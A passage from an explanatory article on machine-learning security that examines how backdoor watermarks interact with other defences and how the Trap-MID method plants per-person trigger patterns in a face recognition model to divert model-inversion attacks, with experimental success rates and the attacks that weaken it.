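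That mistake points to a wider limitation of the rules, which depend on whether a watermark uses a backdoor but not on how many examples carry it or whether they share a label. In their tests, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan stamped a white square on 10% of the training pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, that is 6,000 pictures with the same pattern and label, yet the rules treat them like 100 unrelated pictures with random labels. The researchers took the conflict with DP-SGD from the earlier study and did not test it again with the stamped pictures. The procedure also doesn't account for the model's accuracy, so it could approve a combination that makes the model useless.

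Szyller and Asokan point out that the problem becomes harder when different companies supply the data, train the model and run the service. The data supplier might use radioactive marks, the training platform might plant triggers, and the company running the service might want protection against adversarial examples. The companies might not know that their measures conflict. In his 2025 talk *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, Asokan still rated the use of several defences at once as "Needs work".

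### Triggers as a privacy defence

Planted triggers can also protect training data. *Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) uses them against model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct what a person in the training data looks like. The attacker trains an image generator on public faces, then searches for a realistic face that the model confidently recognises as that person.

Differential privacy is poorly suited to stopping this attack. Liu and Chen trained and tested their face recognition model on about 30 pictures of each of 1,000 people, and a guarantee that hides any one picture doesn't hide what one person's pictures have in common. They cite earlier work in which differential privacy failed to stop model inversion unless the model lost too much accuracy.

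They instead give the attacker something easier to find than the real face. Each person $y$ gets a faint pattern $k_y$, which the owner blends into any picture $x$:

$$
\Pi_y(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha k_y .
$$

The model learns to recognise every picture with this pattern as person $y$, whoever it shows. A second network classifies pictures as patterned or normal, and the owner adjusts the patterns until the network often misclassifies them. An attacker searching for a natural-looking face that the model recognises as $y$ is then likely to find a stranger's face with the pattern added.

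Liu and Chen prove a result that explains when this should work. Let $a$ measure how much more strongly the model responds to patterned pictures than to real pictures of the person, and let $b$ measure how unnatural the patterned pictures are. Then, on average,

$$
\mathbb E\big[\log p_f(\Pi_Y(X)\mid Y)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\log p_f(X\mid Y)\big]+a-b ,
$$

where $p_f(\cdot\mid Y)$ is the distribution of pictures that the model associates with person $Y$. If $a$ is larger than $b$, patterned pictures fit the model's idea of the person better than real ones do. This makes a successful trap more likely, but doesn't guarantee it.

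In the experiments, the attacker had the model's weights. A separate classifier judged whether each reconstructed face looked like the right person.

| Attack | Success, normal model | Success, model with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| KED-MI | 56.5% | 9.2% |
| PLG-MI | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| KED-MI with distillation (LOMMA) | 79.5% | 61.3% |
| PLG-MI, adapted to avoid the triggers | not applicable | 70.4% |

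PLG-MI, the strongest attack on the normal model, had success rates of at least 89% against three earlier defences. A detector found signs of the planted patterns in 79% of the faces that PLG-MI reconstructed from the protected model, which supports the explanation. The defence lowered the model's accuracy from 86.2% to 81.4%.

Distillation weakens the defence for the same reason that it removes watermarks. The student model never learns the patterns, so the attacker can search the student instead of the protected model. In the adapted attack in the last row, the attacker had more information, including what the patterned pictures look like inside the network. The attack's success rate varied between the five protected models, with a standard deviation of 35 points. Its average success rate fell to 31.0% when the public faces came from a different collection.

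These results show that planting triggers doesn't always make a model leak more. But these triggers were designed to reduce one kind of leak, with a pattern for every person and a large share of the training devoted to the patterns. A set of 100 abstract images probably wouldn't have this effect, and the experiments don't show whether the patterns make membership inference easier or harder.

The patterns could in principle also serve as a watermark, since only a copy of the model should respond to them. But the two uses are hard to combine, because the privacy defence relies on attackers finding the patterns, while an ownership test needs them to stay secret. Anyone who runs the inversion attack may obtain images that set off the triggers, and could use them to filter the owner's queries or to make the system mistake a stranger for someone it was trained to recognise.
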